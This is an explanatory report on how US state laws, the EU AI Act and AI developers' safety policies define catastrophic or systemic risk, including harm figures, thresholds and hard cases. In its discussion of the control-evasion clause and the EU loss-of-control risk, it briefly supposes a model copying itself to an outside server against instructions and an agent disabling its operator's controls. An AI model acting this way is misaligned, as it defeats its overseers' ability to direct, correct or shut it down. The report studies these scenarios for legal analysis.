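# Catastrophic Risk in AI Law and in Developers' Safety Policies: Definitions by Harm and Thresholds by Actor

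## Two ways to say when an AI model is too dangerous

In AI law and policy, catastrophic risk is the risk that a highly capable AI model will contribute to harm on a very large scale, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois used a harm-based definition to specify where that risk begins. They named kinds of harm and gave figures for their size. AI developers had started earlier, and for misuse they mostly chose actor-based thresholds, which describe a kind of person or group and the help a model would give them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI falls between the two approaches. Companies that sign it must work out how a harm could come about and how large it could be, but they set risk tiers by what a model can do.

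A model that could help a biology graduate make a known pathogen would be judged by different criteria under California law and Anthropic's safety policy. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the main question is whether more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured in a single incident. That figure doesn't depend on what the graduate studied or how much of the work they could have done alone. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, bases its threshold on whom the model could help. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares Anthropic's policy with eleven others in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In the version quoted there, the threshold includes no number of victims. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make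 or obtain a biological weapon and deploy it.

Much of the time the two tests will probably point the same way, since a working biological weapon can often hurt more than 50 people. They can come apart, though. Suppose the pathogen spreads badly and could make twenty people seriously ill. The graduate has had a great deal of help, and the legal figure is still out of reach. Or suppose the model is useless to the graduate but saves a team of trained virologists a year of work on something far worse. A threshold written for novices stays uncrossed while the possible deaths run into the thousands. (Several developers, Anthropic among them, have further thresholds for more capable groups.)

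The difference between the two definitions matters because both apply to the same companies. The state laws require the largest developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and then to follow what they have published. So a company has to find a way to relate its own threshold, which describes a graduate who receives help, to the legislature's definition, which is based on the number of people hurt.

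### The basic terms

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The models behind the well-known chatbots are examples. In everyday use, a frontier model is one of the most capable foundation models of its time. The state laws define the term more narrowly, based only on how much computation went into training.

A developer's safety policy is a public document that sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. The state laws use the term "frontier AI framework" for the document they require.

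Most of these policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards become necessary. Some thresholds concern what a model could do by itself, such as automating AI research. Others, the actor-based thresholds, concern what it could help a person do.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. The baseline is the tools and information the person has without the model. Suppose 2 in 100 biology graduates who tried to make the pathogen would succeed with textbooks, a search engine and the published literature, and 10 in 100 would succeed if they also had the model. The uplift is 8 in 100. If the baseline also includes an older AI model that anyone can download, and 7 in 100 would succeed with that, the new model's uplift falls to 3 in 100 even though its capabilities haven't changed. A developer's choice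 of baseline can therefore determine whether a model crosses the threshold. In the policy version that METR quotes, OpenAI fixed its baseline for biological and chemical threats at the tools available in 2021, which excludes later AI systems from the comparison.

### From a test result to a safeguard

Before any testing, the developer sets out a threat model, which is a plausible route by which an AI system could lead to catastrophe. For biological weapons, the steps might be choosing an agent, acquiring it, growing it and releasing it. The developer then asks which AI capabilities would enable someone to follow that route who could not do so today, and defines the threshold as those capabilities. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along such a route.

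Evaluators then test the model. They may ask it questions written by biology experts and compare its answers with those of experts, or they may run an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. Anthropic used both methods on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. It ran uplift trials with novices, measured how well the model automated parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark. Seven of the twelve companies also commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in testing, since a less thorough test could miss a dangerous ability.

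Someone at the company must then judge whether the scores and trial results amount to "significant help to a graduate who wants a weapon", because no test measures that directly. OpenAI, for instance, concluded that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but another team might have read the same evidence differently. Microsoft deliberately keeps its thresholds qualitative and argues that they need to stay flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmark scores, which are easier to check but less closely tied to the actual danger.

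If the company decides that the model has crossed the threshold, the policy prescribes security and deployment measures. The security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. The deployment measures limit who has access and include protections in the model itself that keep users from reaching the dangerous ability. OpenAI's policy has two levels. A model at the "High" level may not be deployed until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development. For cases where the safeguards are not ready, nine of the twelve policies contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development.

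This sequence is common but not universal. METR found capability thresholds in nine policies and none in those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

### Who is covered

The three state laws use the same two thresholds, one for computation and one for revenue. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California's act contains both figures, the New York State Senate (2026) repeated them in its amending bill, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives them for Illinois.

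Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, which the law defines as four kinds of event. Only large developers, those above the revenue line, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the compute line would have to report an incident, but would have no legal duty to set any threshold in advance.

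The compute threshold is a stand-in for whether a model is advanced enough to worry about, and the revenue threshold for whether its developer can afford to comply. Neither defines what counts as catastrophic, and lawmakers have moved both for ordinary political reasons. The compute threshold mirrors the one in Executive Order 14110, an earlier federal order that attached reporting duties to models of that size, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Legislators raised the revenue threshold in California's bill from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That change exempted some companies from the heavier duties but did not reduce the harm their models could cause.

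California's act also treats the definition of catastrophic risk separately from the definitions of models and developers when it provides for updates. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but this duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

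The duties on frontier models apply only above 10^26 training operations, so they do not cover a model trained with 10^25 that helps the biology graduate, however many people the pathogen could kill. They probably also exclude a specialised tool trained only on genetic sequences, because it lacks the generality of a foundation model. The legislators acknowledged at least part of this gap in the act's findings, where they wrote that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be necessary. Passing 10^26 operations does not in itself make a model dangerous, but it does mean that the developer has to start answering questions about it.

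In Europe, the relevant class is general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Here too, a model is placed in the class before anyone judges whether it poses a particular danger. A company that has signed the Code of Practice makes that judgment using measurable systemic risk tiers, which it must define at least partly by model capabilities.

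Developers' own policies do not need a legal class of models, because each company decides which of its models to test. The weakness of these voluntary policies is that they do not cover companies that have not written one.

### From voluntary policies to statutes

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first one appeared that September. Sixteen companies promised to publish their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025.

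In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence, and a state working group then drew up recommendations. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the next bill, SB 53, as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. The EU's Code of Practice came out in July 2025, while the legislature was still considering SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

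SB 53's opening findings help explain why one system has two such different definitions. The legislators observed that publishing frameworks was already industry practice among the major developers, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. They made the frameworks compulsory, added a definition of catastrophe, and left the companies to set the thresholds in their own frameworks.

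New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered developers that had spent $100 million or more on computing power, and it prohibited the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. On March 27, 2026, she signed the final version, which the law firm Davis Polk describes as much closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed the third law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Most of it also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and to pay for a yearly independent audit start on January 1, 2028. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force.

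### Federal preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. SB 53 has a clause saying the act does not apply wherever federal law preempts it. Nothing has triggered that clause so far. As Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29, the main federal attempts at preemption over the past year were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

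The executive order President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, and his organisation has said the Commission has none either. No court has settled the matter, and Colorado replaced its law before a judge could rule on the lawsuits against it.

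Congress could do what the executive has not. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft with a three-year limit on state legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on July 23. LegiScan's legislative tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists the bill as pending.

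The bill would keep the states' definition of catastrophe almost intact but change which developers are covered. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the harm thresholds remain about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and the compute threshold remains 10^26. But a "large" developer would need revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. A third tier would begin at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A new federal official could raise these revenue and spending thresholds by rule.

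In that July summary, the preemption clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws by name and would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in frontier-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. Trahan has since changed her position. On November 19 her office called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast expects the issue to carry over to a House with a Democratic majority in January. It is still undecided who would judge which law is "more protective". Since the federal and state harm figures are nearly the same, the comparison would probably depend on duties such as audits and reporting deadlines.

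## Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois law

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. California's version came first. It stands in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted bill, gives it in full. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above a certain size. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property must exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

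- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- act with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

A large harm is therefore not enough by itself. Suppose a hospital group relies on a frontier model to draw up dosing tables, the tables are wrong, and 200 patients die, four times the legal figure. The risk of such an accident is not a catastrophic risk under the act, however foreseeable it was, because the model didn't help with a weapon, carry out an unsupervised crime or escape anyone's control.

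Much of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and its rules on public statements, whistleblowers and critical safety incidents also use the term. But SB 53 doesn't ban companies from releasing models that pose a catastrophic risk, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

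### Likelihood and contribution

SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "cyberattack" or "incident". In general legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position could have anticipated it, and material if it is big enough to matter to someone making a decision. The definition of catastrophic risk is exact about the size of the harm, but neither word sets a minimum probability. A one-in-ten chance that a model will help to kill 1,000 people must surely count and a one-in-a-billion chance surely doesn't, but the act sets no cutoff between them.

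"Material" also differs from "unreasonable", the word in the vetoed bill. A risk can be material even if it is well worth taking, whereas whether it is unreasonable depends partly on how much society benefits from taking it and what it would cost to reduce.

The risk can come from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can exist before any release. It comes from storage if a company keeps an unreleased model's weights on a badly secured server where a terrorist group could steal them, and from use if the company's engineers run the model internally and lose control of it.

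"Materially contributing" to a harm requires less than causing it. A biological attack needs a person who wants to carry it out, equipment, and perhaps a supplier who fails to ask questions. Each can contribute to the same deaths, and so can a model, even if it isn't the decisive factor. A late version of *SB 1047* was worded slightly more strongly, covering models that would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. "Enable" suggests that the harm would not have been possible without the model. SB 53 contains no test of how large a contribution must be.

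This becomes a practical problem when someone else has altered the model. Three trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, asked the legislature to state that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified its model. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 11, 2025 hearing. The enacted definition has no such limit. If a company publishes a model's weights and a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the model to make a weapon that kills people, the company's deployment may still have contributed materially to the deaths. Whether it did would probably depend on how easily the company could have foreseen the change.

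### Counting people, money and incidents

"More than 50" means at least 51 people. Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together, because the phrase is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". On that reading, 20 dead and 31 seriously injured would be enough. Casualties and property damage don't count together, so an attack that kills 45 people, injures nobody else and destroys $950 million worth of buildings falls below both figures, although most people would call it a catastrophe.

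Property can be "tangible or intangible", which includes data and software as well as buildings. A fall in share value doesn't count toward the total, even if investors lose $5 billion because a company's share price drops after an attack. The September analysis lists this exclusion among the changes that answered opponents' concerns, but doesn't give the reasons for it. The exclusion has a practical effect because bad news about a very large company can cut its market value by more than $1 billion in an hour.

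It is less clear whether lost income counts as "damage to, or loss of, property", the phrase in the enacted SB 53. A factory that stands idle for a week after a cyberattack loses sales, but its machines may be undamaged. An earlier draft of the bill covered damage to "rights in money or property", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing that July. That wording might have covered lost sales more easily than the enacted phrase does.

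The sentence is also ambiguous about whether the single-incident rule applies to both kinds of harm or only to property damage. "Arising from a single incident" comes straight after the property figure, so a lawyer could argue that it limits only property damage. In September, the committee's staff applied the rule to both, listing the two kinds of harm and then writing that "such harm" must arise from a single incident. The narrower reading would also have an odd result, because the three kinds of model conduct are attached to the word "incident". If that part of the sentence applied only to property damage, any 51 deaths to which a model contributed would qualify, including the hospital deaths above.

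### What the model must do

In the weapons clause, "expert-level" describes the help, not the person who receives it. The legislators named no actor, so the clause applies equally to a student, a terrorist cell and a government laboratory. Suppose the biology graduate from the previous section and an experienced virologist ask a model the same question about growing a pathogen and get the same answer. If only an expert could have given that answer, the model has given both expert-level assistance. The graduate gains far more from it. That gain would be the main question under an actor-based threshold, but under the statute it matters only indirectly, as evidence of whether the help contributed materially to a harm.

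Conversely, a model might give the graduate a lot of uplift through patient coaching in basic technique, such as how to keep a culture sterile or which incubator to buy. A competent laboratory technician could have taught the same things, so a court probably wouldn't call any single answer expert-level, though the answers may qualify when taken together. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September that all three kinds of conduct would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. It compared a search engine, which can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a frontier model, which can combine that information and guide the person through making one. In that example the expertise lies in the combining and guiding, so a long run of simple answers could amount to expert help.

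The clause covers the "creation or release" of a weapon and doesn't mention acquiring one. Anthropic's threshold includes people who obtain an existing weapon. Under the statute, a developer whose model helped someone steal a finished nerve agent could argue that the model had helped with neither creation nor release.

The weapons clause mainly addresses misuse by a person, but the clause on cyberattacks and crimes mostly leaves such misuse out. It covers a cyberattack or crime only if there is no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and supervision by a dishonest person still counts. If a hacker closely supervises a model while it breaks into a bank, the attack falls outside the clause. The clause is therefore narrower than the danger the committee's staff described in the same analysis, where they warned that AI lowers technical barriers for attackers, including state-sponsored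 ones.

The list of crimes is also short and omits arson. If an unsupervised AI agent started fires that destroyed $2 billion worth of warehouses and hurt nobody, the damage would be twice the legal figure, but the agent would have committed no listed crime. The July draft covered any "serious or violent felony", a category that includes arson in California.

Murder is a further difficulty because it depends on what the killer intended or knew. Suppose an unsupervised agent misroutes trains and 60 passengers die. A human dispatcher who made the same mistake might be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, but not of murder. To apply the clause, a court would have to decide whether to attribute a state of mind to the agent, and if so which one. The vetoed bill addressed this with wording that SB 53 lacks. The bill's amended text, included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's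 *SB 1047* (2024), has a clause about conduct that would be a felony if a human did it "with the requisite mental state".

The clause on evading control requires neither a crime nor the absence of humans. A model that copies itself to an outside server against its developer's instructions easily fits the clause. It is much less clear whether an agent fits if a bug keeps it running for ten seconds after a stop command. The high harm thresholds keep the clause from covering trivial malfunctions. The clause can also cover some cases that the other clauses miss. For example, it would cover the risk from the agent that burned down the warehouses if that agent had first disabled its operator's controls.

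### What the definition leaves out

The most important exclusion covers risks from information that the public can already get, in a "substantially similar form", from a source other than a foundation model. It works much like a baseline in a developer's policy, comparing the model with libraries, websites and published papers but not with other foundation models. OpenAI's choice of 2021 as its baseline year had a similar effect.

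California's legislators reached this wording after trying three others. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* describes an early version of the bill that covered a harm only if it would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, which is close to a legal test of uplift. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped this requirement in June 2024 because it could exempt too much. The committee gave the example of an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree. The bill might not have covered the killings, because the robot's creator could just as easily have committed them with a knife.

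The bill's sponsors said they had wanted to exempt only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee therefore replaced the test with an exclusion for publicly accessible information, but conceded that the exclusion was imperfect. It would in effect give AI companies some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that largely shields them from liability for what their users post. It would also cover dangerous information that was online only because another advanced AI had produced it.

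A later version of SB 1047 limited the exclusion to what an ordinary person could reasonably find. In the LessWrong forum discussion *My takes on SB 1047*, one participant argued that the exclusion was still very wide, because smaller models that the bill did not regulate already made nearly all existing information available to ordinary people. On this argument, a regulated model would almost have to produce something new before its developer was responsible. SB 53 largely meets this objection with the words "from a source other than a foundation model", which keep information that people can get only from another foundation model within the definition.

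The remaining dispute is likely to be about "substantially similar form". Suppose the steps for making a toxin are scattered over nine papers in three languages, one of the papers contains an error, and a model combines them into a single corrected protocol. The protocol itself isn't public, though every fact in it may be. A developer would say that the exclusion applies. A regulator could reply, using the committee's comparison with a search engine, that combining the pieces is the help the legislators were worried about. The regulator's argument seems stronger, since a working protocol differs from nine papers that don't quite fit together.

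The stabbing robot is no longer a problem because the exclusion covers only information. The robot's use of a knife is a physical act, so it isn't exempt, however much has been published about knives.

The definition also has two shorter exclusions. The first covers lawful activity of the federal government, so if the armed forces use a frontier model in a lawful strike that kills 60 people, the risk of those deaths is outside the definition. State and foreign governments have no such exemption. The second covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute. This seems to add little, because the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models end up inside larger products. For example, if a criminal's hacking toolkit uses a frontier model only to translate its menus, the model's developer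 can point to this clause.

### How the figures changed

SB 1047 used the phrase "mass casualties" without defining it or setting a number of deaths. In the June 2024 version, the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted only if it resulted in mass casualties. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and serious crimes by autonomous models counted if they led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Another clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity. That clause made the bill harder to evade but left developers less sure of what it covered.

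The July 2025 draft of SB 53 replaced "mass casualties" with more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, and doubled the monetary threshold to $1 billion. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act that year with nearly the same thresholds: 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. By September, SB 53's casualty threshold had fallen to 50.

| Version of the California bill | People | Property damage | Events that count together | Cyberattack directed by a person |
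|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | Related cyberattacks | Counts if aimed at critical infrastructure |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Counts |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident | Does not count |

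The committee analyses give only one reason for any of these figures. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the high threshold would capture "only the most dire situations". That explains why the legislators wanted a large number, but it would justify 80 or 500 as well as 100. Neither of the 2025 analyses compares the figures with past disasters or estimates of what an AI-assisted attack could do.

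The change from 100 to 50 has no recorded explanation. The September analysis lists thirteen ways in which the author had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Halving the number isn't among them, since a lower number widens the definition. The change may have been a trade for narrower wording elsewhere, though the analysis mentions no such bargain. Between July and September, the bill lost the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", and the clause on cyberattacks was narrowed from "conduct or assist in" to attacks without meaningful human oversight. With these changes, the enacted law covers a biological attack that injures 70 people, which the July draft did not, but it no longer covers most cyberattacks that a criminal would direct.

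The July draft also referred to harm "involving a dangerous capability", which it defined as a model's capacity to do certain things, while the enacted text refers to an incident in which a model does them. The draft was closer to developers' existing policies, whose thresholds describe capabilities. The enacted definition still concerns a risk, so the incident need not have happened, but a developer now has to consider what event could occur, not just list the model's abilities.

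Inflation will slowly lower the dollar figure in real terms. SB 1047 provided for a yearly adjustment from 2026, but the definition in SB 53 does not. California's annual review of definitions leaves out catastrophic risk, so a proposal to change the figures may come from another state first. New York's AI office must produce a yearly report from 2028, and the Illinois bill requires one from 2029. Each report can include recommended updates to any part of that state's act.

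### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature repealed its original text and adopted California's definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same harms, three kinds of conduct and exclusions as SB 53, differing only in numbering and in whether figures are spelled out. A separate section contains the rule that a loss of equity value doesn't count.

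The laws differ in the provisions surrounding the definition. The New York act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities there. It also provides that nothing in it prevents a large developer from arguing that another person, entity or factor was responsible for a harm. Such an argument would not change the meaning of "materially contribute", but a dispute over a real disaster would probably begin with one. The developer would blame the attacker, the laboratory that sold the materials, or whoever removed the model's safeguards.

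Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the Illinois law as substantially modelled on the other two. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text, has the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion and the same weapons clause. An earlier stage of the bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has California's exclusions for public information, federal activity and other software. Its definition of deployment differs by one word. California and New York exclude giving an outsider access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, and the Illinois bill adds "researching" to that list. This probably changes little for catastrophic risk, which can also come from development, storage or use.

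Courts in California, New York and Illinois could interpret "single incident" or "material" differently, even where the statutes use identical wording. None of these courts is bound by what a California legislative committee wrote about that state's bill.

### Hard cases

Suppose an attacker uses a model's expert-level help to release a nerve agent in a station, and 40 people die. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries combined, so 11 serious injuries would bring the harm above it, and few attacks kill 40 people and leave everyone else unhurt. Even if nobody else is hurt, there may still have been a catastrophic risk, because the definition depends on what was foreseeable before the attack. A developer that could foresee a one-in-five chance of more than 50 casualties had good reason to treat the risk as catastrophic, and the lower toll may have been luck, for instance because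 a train was half empty. Conversely, an attack that kills 60 people might have been so hard to foresee that no catastrophic risk existed in the legal sense.

If 20 users who don't know each other each carry out a poisoning with help from the same model, and each seriously injures five people, the total is 100 victims. That is twice the legal figure of 50, but it is spread over 20 incidents with five victims each. The model's developer could know from its own records that this pattern was likely, and the risk would still not be catastrophic under the act. The poisonings might also fall outside the act because SB 53 does not define a chemical weapon, and a household poison in someone's food might not be one.

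The result is less certain if the poisonings are connected. One person who poisons five people in each of 20 towns under a single plan would have fitted the July draft's "scheme, or course of conduct". The legislators removed those words, which suggests that separate attacks are no longer counted together even when the same person carries them out. If the model gives a recipe to one user, who passes it to 19 others, someone could argue that this one act of assistance is the "single incident" from which all 100 injuries arise. It is more natural to read "incident" as meaning an attack, but the wording does not rule out the other reading. The single-incident rule is probably the definition's largest gap, because a model with millions of users can do a great deal of damage through many small incidents.

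A cyberattack can cost $3 billion, three times the legal threshold, and still fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to find weaknesses in a payment network and write the malicious code, while gang members choose the targets and approve each step. The definition excludes this attack because there is meaningful human supervision, the gang has no weapon of the listed kinds, and the model does what its users want, so it evades nobody's control. The attack would still be excluded if it shut down hospitals and killed 500 people. The July draft would have covered both versions because it included assistance with a cyberattack.

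If the gang gives one instruction and leaves the model to do everything else for a week, the attack probably qualifies. The act gives no guidance on what counts as "meaningful" between these extremes. As agents get better at long tasks, more attacks will fall between them, with a person approving only a few of the thousands of decisions involved.

Even a fully autonomous version of this attack might not meet the $1 billion threshold. Suppose that $1.6 billion of the $3 billion loss is a fall in share prices, $700 million is lost sales, and $700 million is ransom payments and destroyed data. The fall in share prices is excluded and lost sales may not count, so only the last $700 million is clearly damage to or loss of property.

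In the last case, a new frontier model supplies a recipe for a biological weapon on request. The recipe isn't in any book or paper or on any website, but several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also supply it. The public-information exclusion doesn't apply, because the only other sources are foundation models. The exclusion refers to foundation models of any size, so it doesn't matter that the open-weight models may have used less than 10^26 operations in training and so fall outside the act.

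The developer could also argue that its model would not contribute materially to an attack that anyone could already carry out with a free download. If a court accepted this, the words "other than a foundation model" would have almost no effect, because the question of materiality would bring back the comparison that the legislators ruled out. That is a strong reason to reject the argument. A weaker version is more convincing. If attackers would rather use a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can watch them, they are less likely to use the new one, and the risk might be too small to be material.

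The answer would be different for a specialised tool. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it selected for toxicity instead of against it. The system generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours. Such a system is probably not a foundation model, because it lacks general output. If someone made it freely available, its output would be publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, and a frontier model that gave out substantially similar information would be exempt.

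Someone could also copy the open-weight models' recipe onto a website. The exclusion would then apply if "source" means where a reader finds the information, since the website is not a foundation model, but not if it means where the information originated. The committee pointed to this problem in 2024, and SB 53's wording only partly solves it. On the first reading, every leak of dangerous AI output would reduce what frontier developers have to assess.

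## Systemic risk in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act has no counterpart to the state laws' figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk by where it comes from and how far it can spread. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, such a risk has three features:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models.
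- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the companies that build products on the model and on to their customers.

The article sets no minimum number of people or amount of money for an impact to be "significant". The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, again with no minimum for either. *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples including major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health, but no figures. A single death is enough for a serious incident, which providers must report, but that definition concerns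 harm that has already happened.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the reference point moves whenever someone releases a more capable model. A risk that any three-year-old model also poses is hard to call specific to the frontier, however many people it could hurt. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page updated on July 20, 2026. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so a company whose largest model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train has duties in Europe that it doesn't have in California.

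The EU definition treats some of the hard cases from the state laws differently. California's single-incident rule excludes the 20 unconnected poisoners who each hurt five people. The EU definition has no such rule, and harm that spreads through one widely used model is close to the ordinary meaning of "at scale", though 100 injuries may be too few to affect the EU market. The EU definition can also be harder to meet when the harm occurs outside the EU. A biological attack that injures 70 people in Chile is above California's figure, but under the EU definition a lawyer would also have to show an effect on the EU market.

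The wrong dosing tables that killed 200 hospital patients are harder to classify. A major accident can be a systemic risk, but a weaker model would probably have made even more mistakes, so the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. The hospital group could reply that it would never have trusted a weaker model with the job.

### Four risks that every signatory must assess

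The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but leaves most of the method to the Code of Practice. The Code's official text is on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use its adherence to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Meta is not a signatory.

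*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the text of that chapter, calls the three features above the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk. It adds six characteristics that make a risk more likely to count: the risk grows with a model's capabilities, grows with its reach, can materialise fast, can set off further risks, can be hard to reverse, or can let a few people cause disproportionate harm. The company weighs these six characteristics, none of which comes with a number.

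The drafters disagreed about how wide the term should be. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) recounts, some participants wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers to society, while others wanted equal attention to matters such as fundamental rights. The result was a compromise with two tracks. On the open track, a company draws up its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which of them are systemic. The second track is a fixed list of four "specified" risks, which every signatory must assess whatever it finds on the first:

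- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents that involve such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

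The list consists mostly of extreme dangers. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that fundamental rights hardly appear in it except under manipulation. A company has to consider discrimination and privacy on the open track, but it may conclude that its model poses no such systemic risk.

Even so, the four risks cover more than the three kinds of conduct in the state laws. A model that helped someone swing an election without hurting anybody could fall under manipulation, which has no counterpart in California's law. The first risk expressly includes acquiring a weapon, which California's clause on "creation or release" leaves out. Cyber offence includes attacks directed by people, most of which California's legislators dropped from SB 53 in the summer of 2025.

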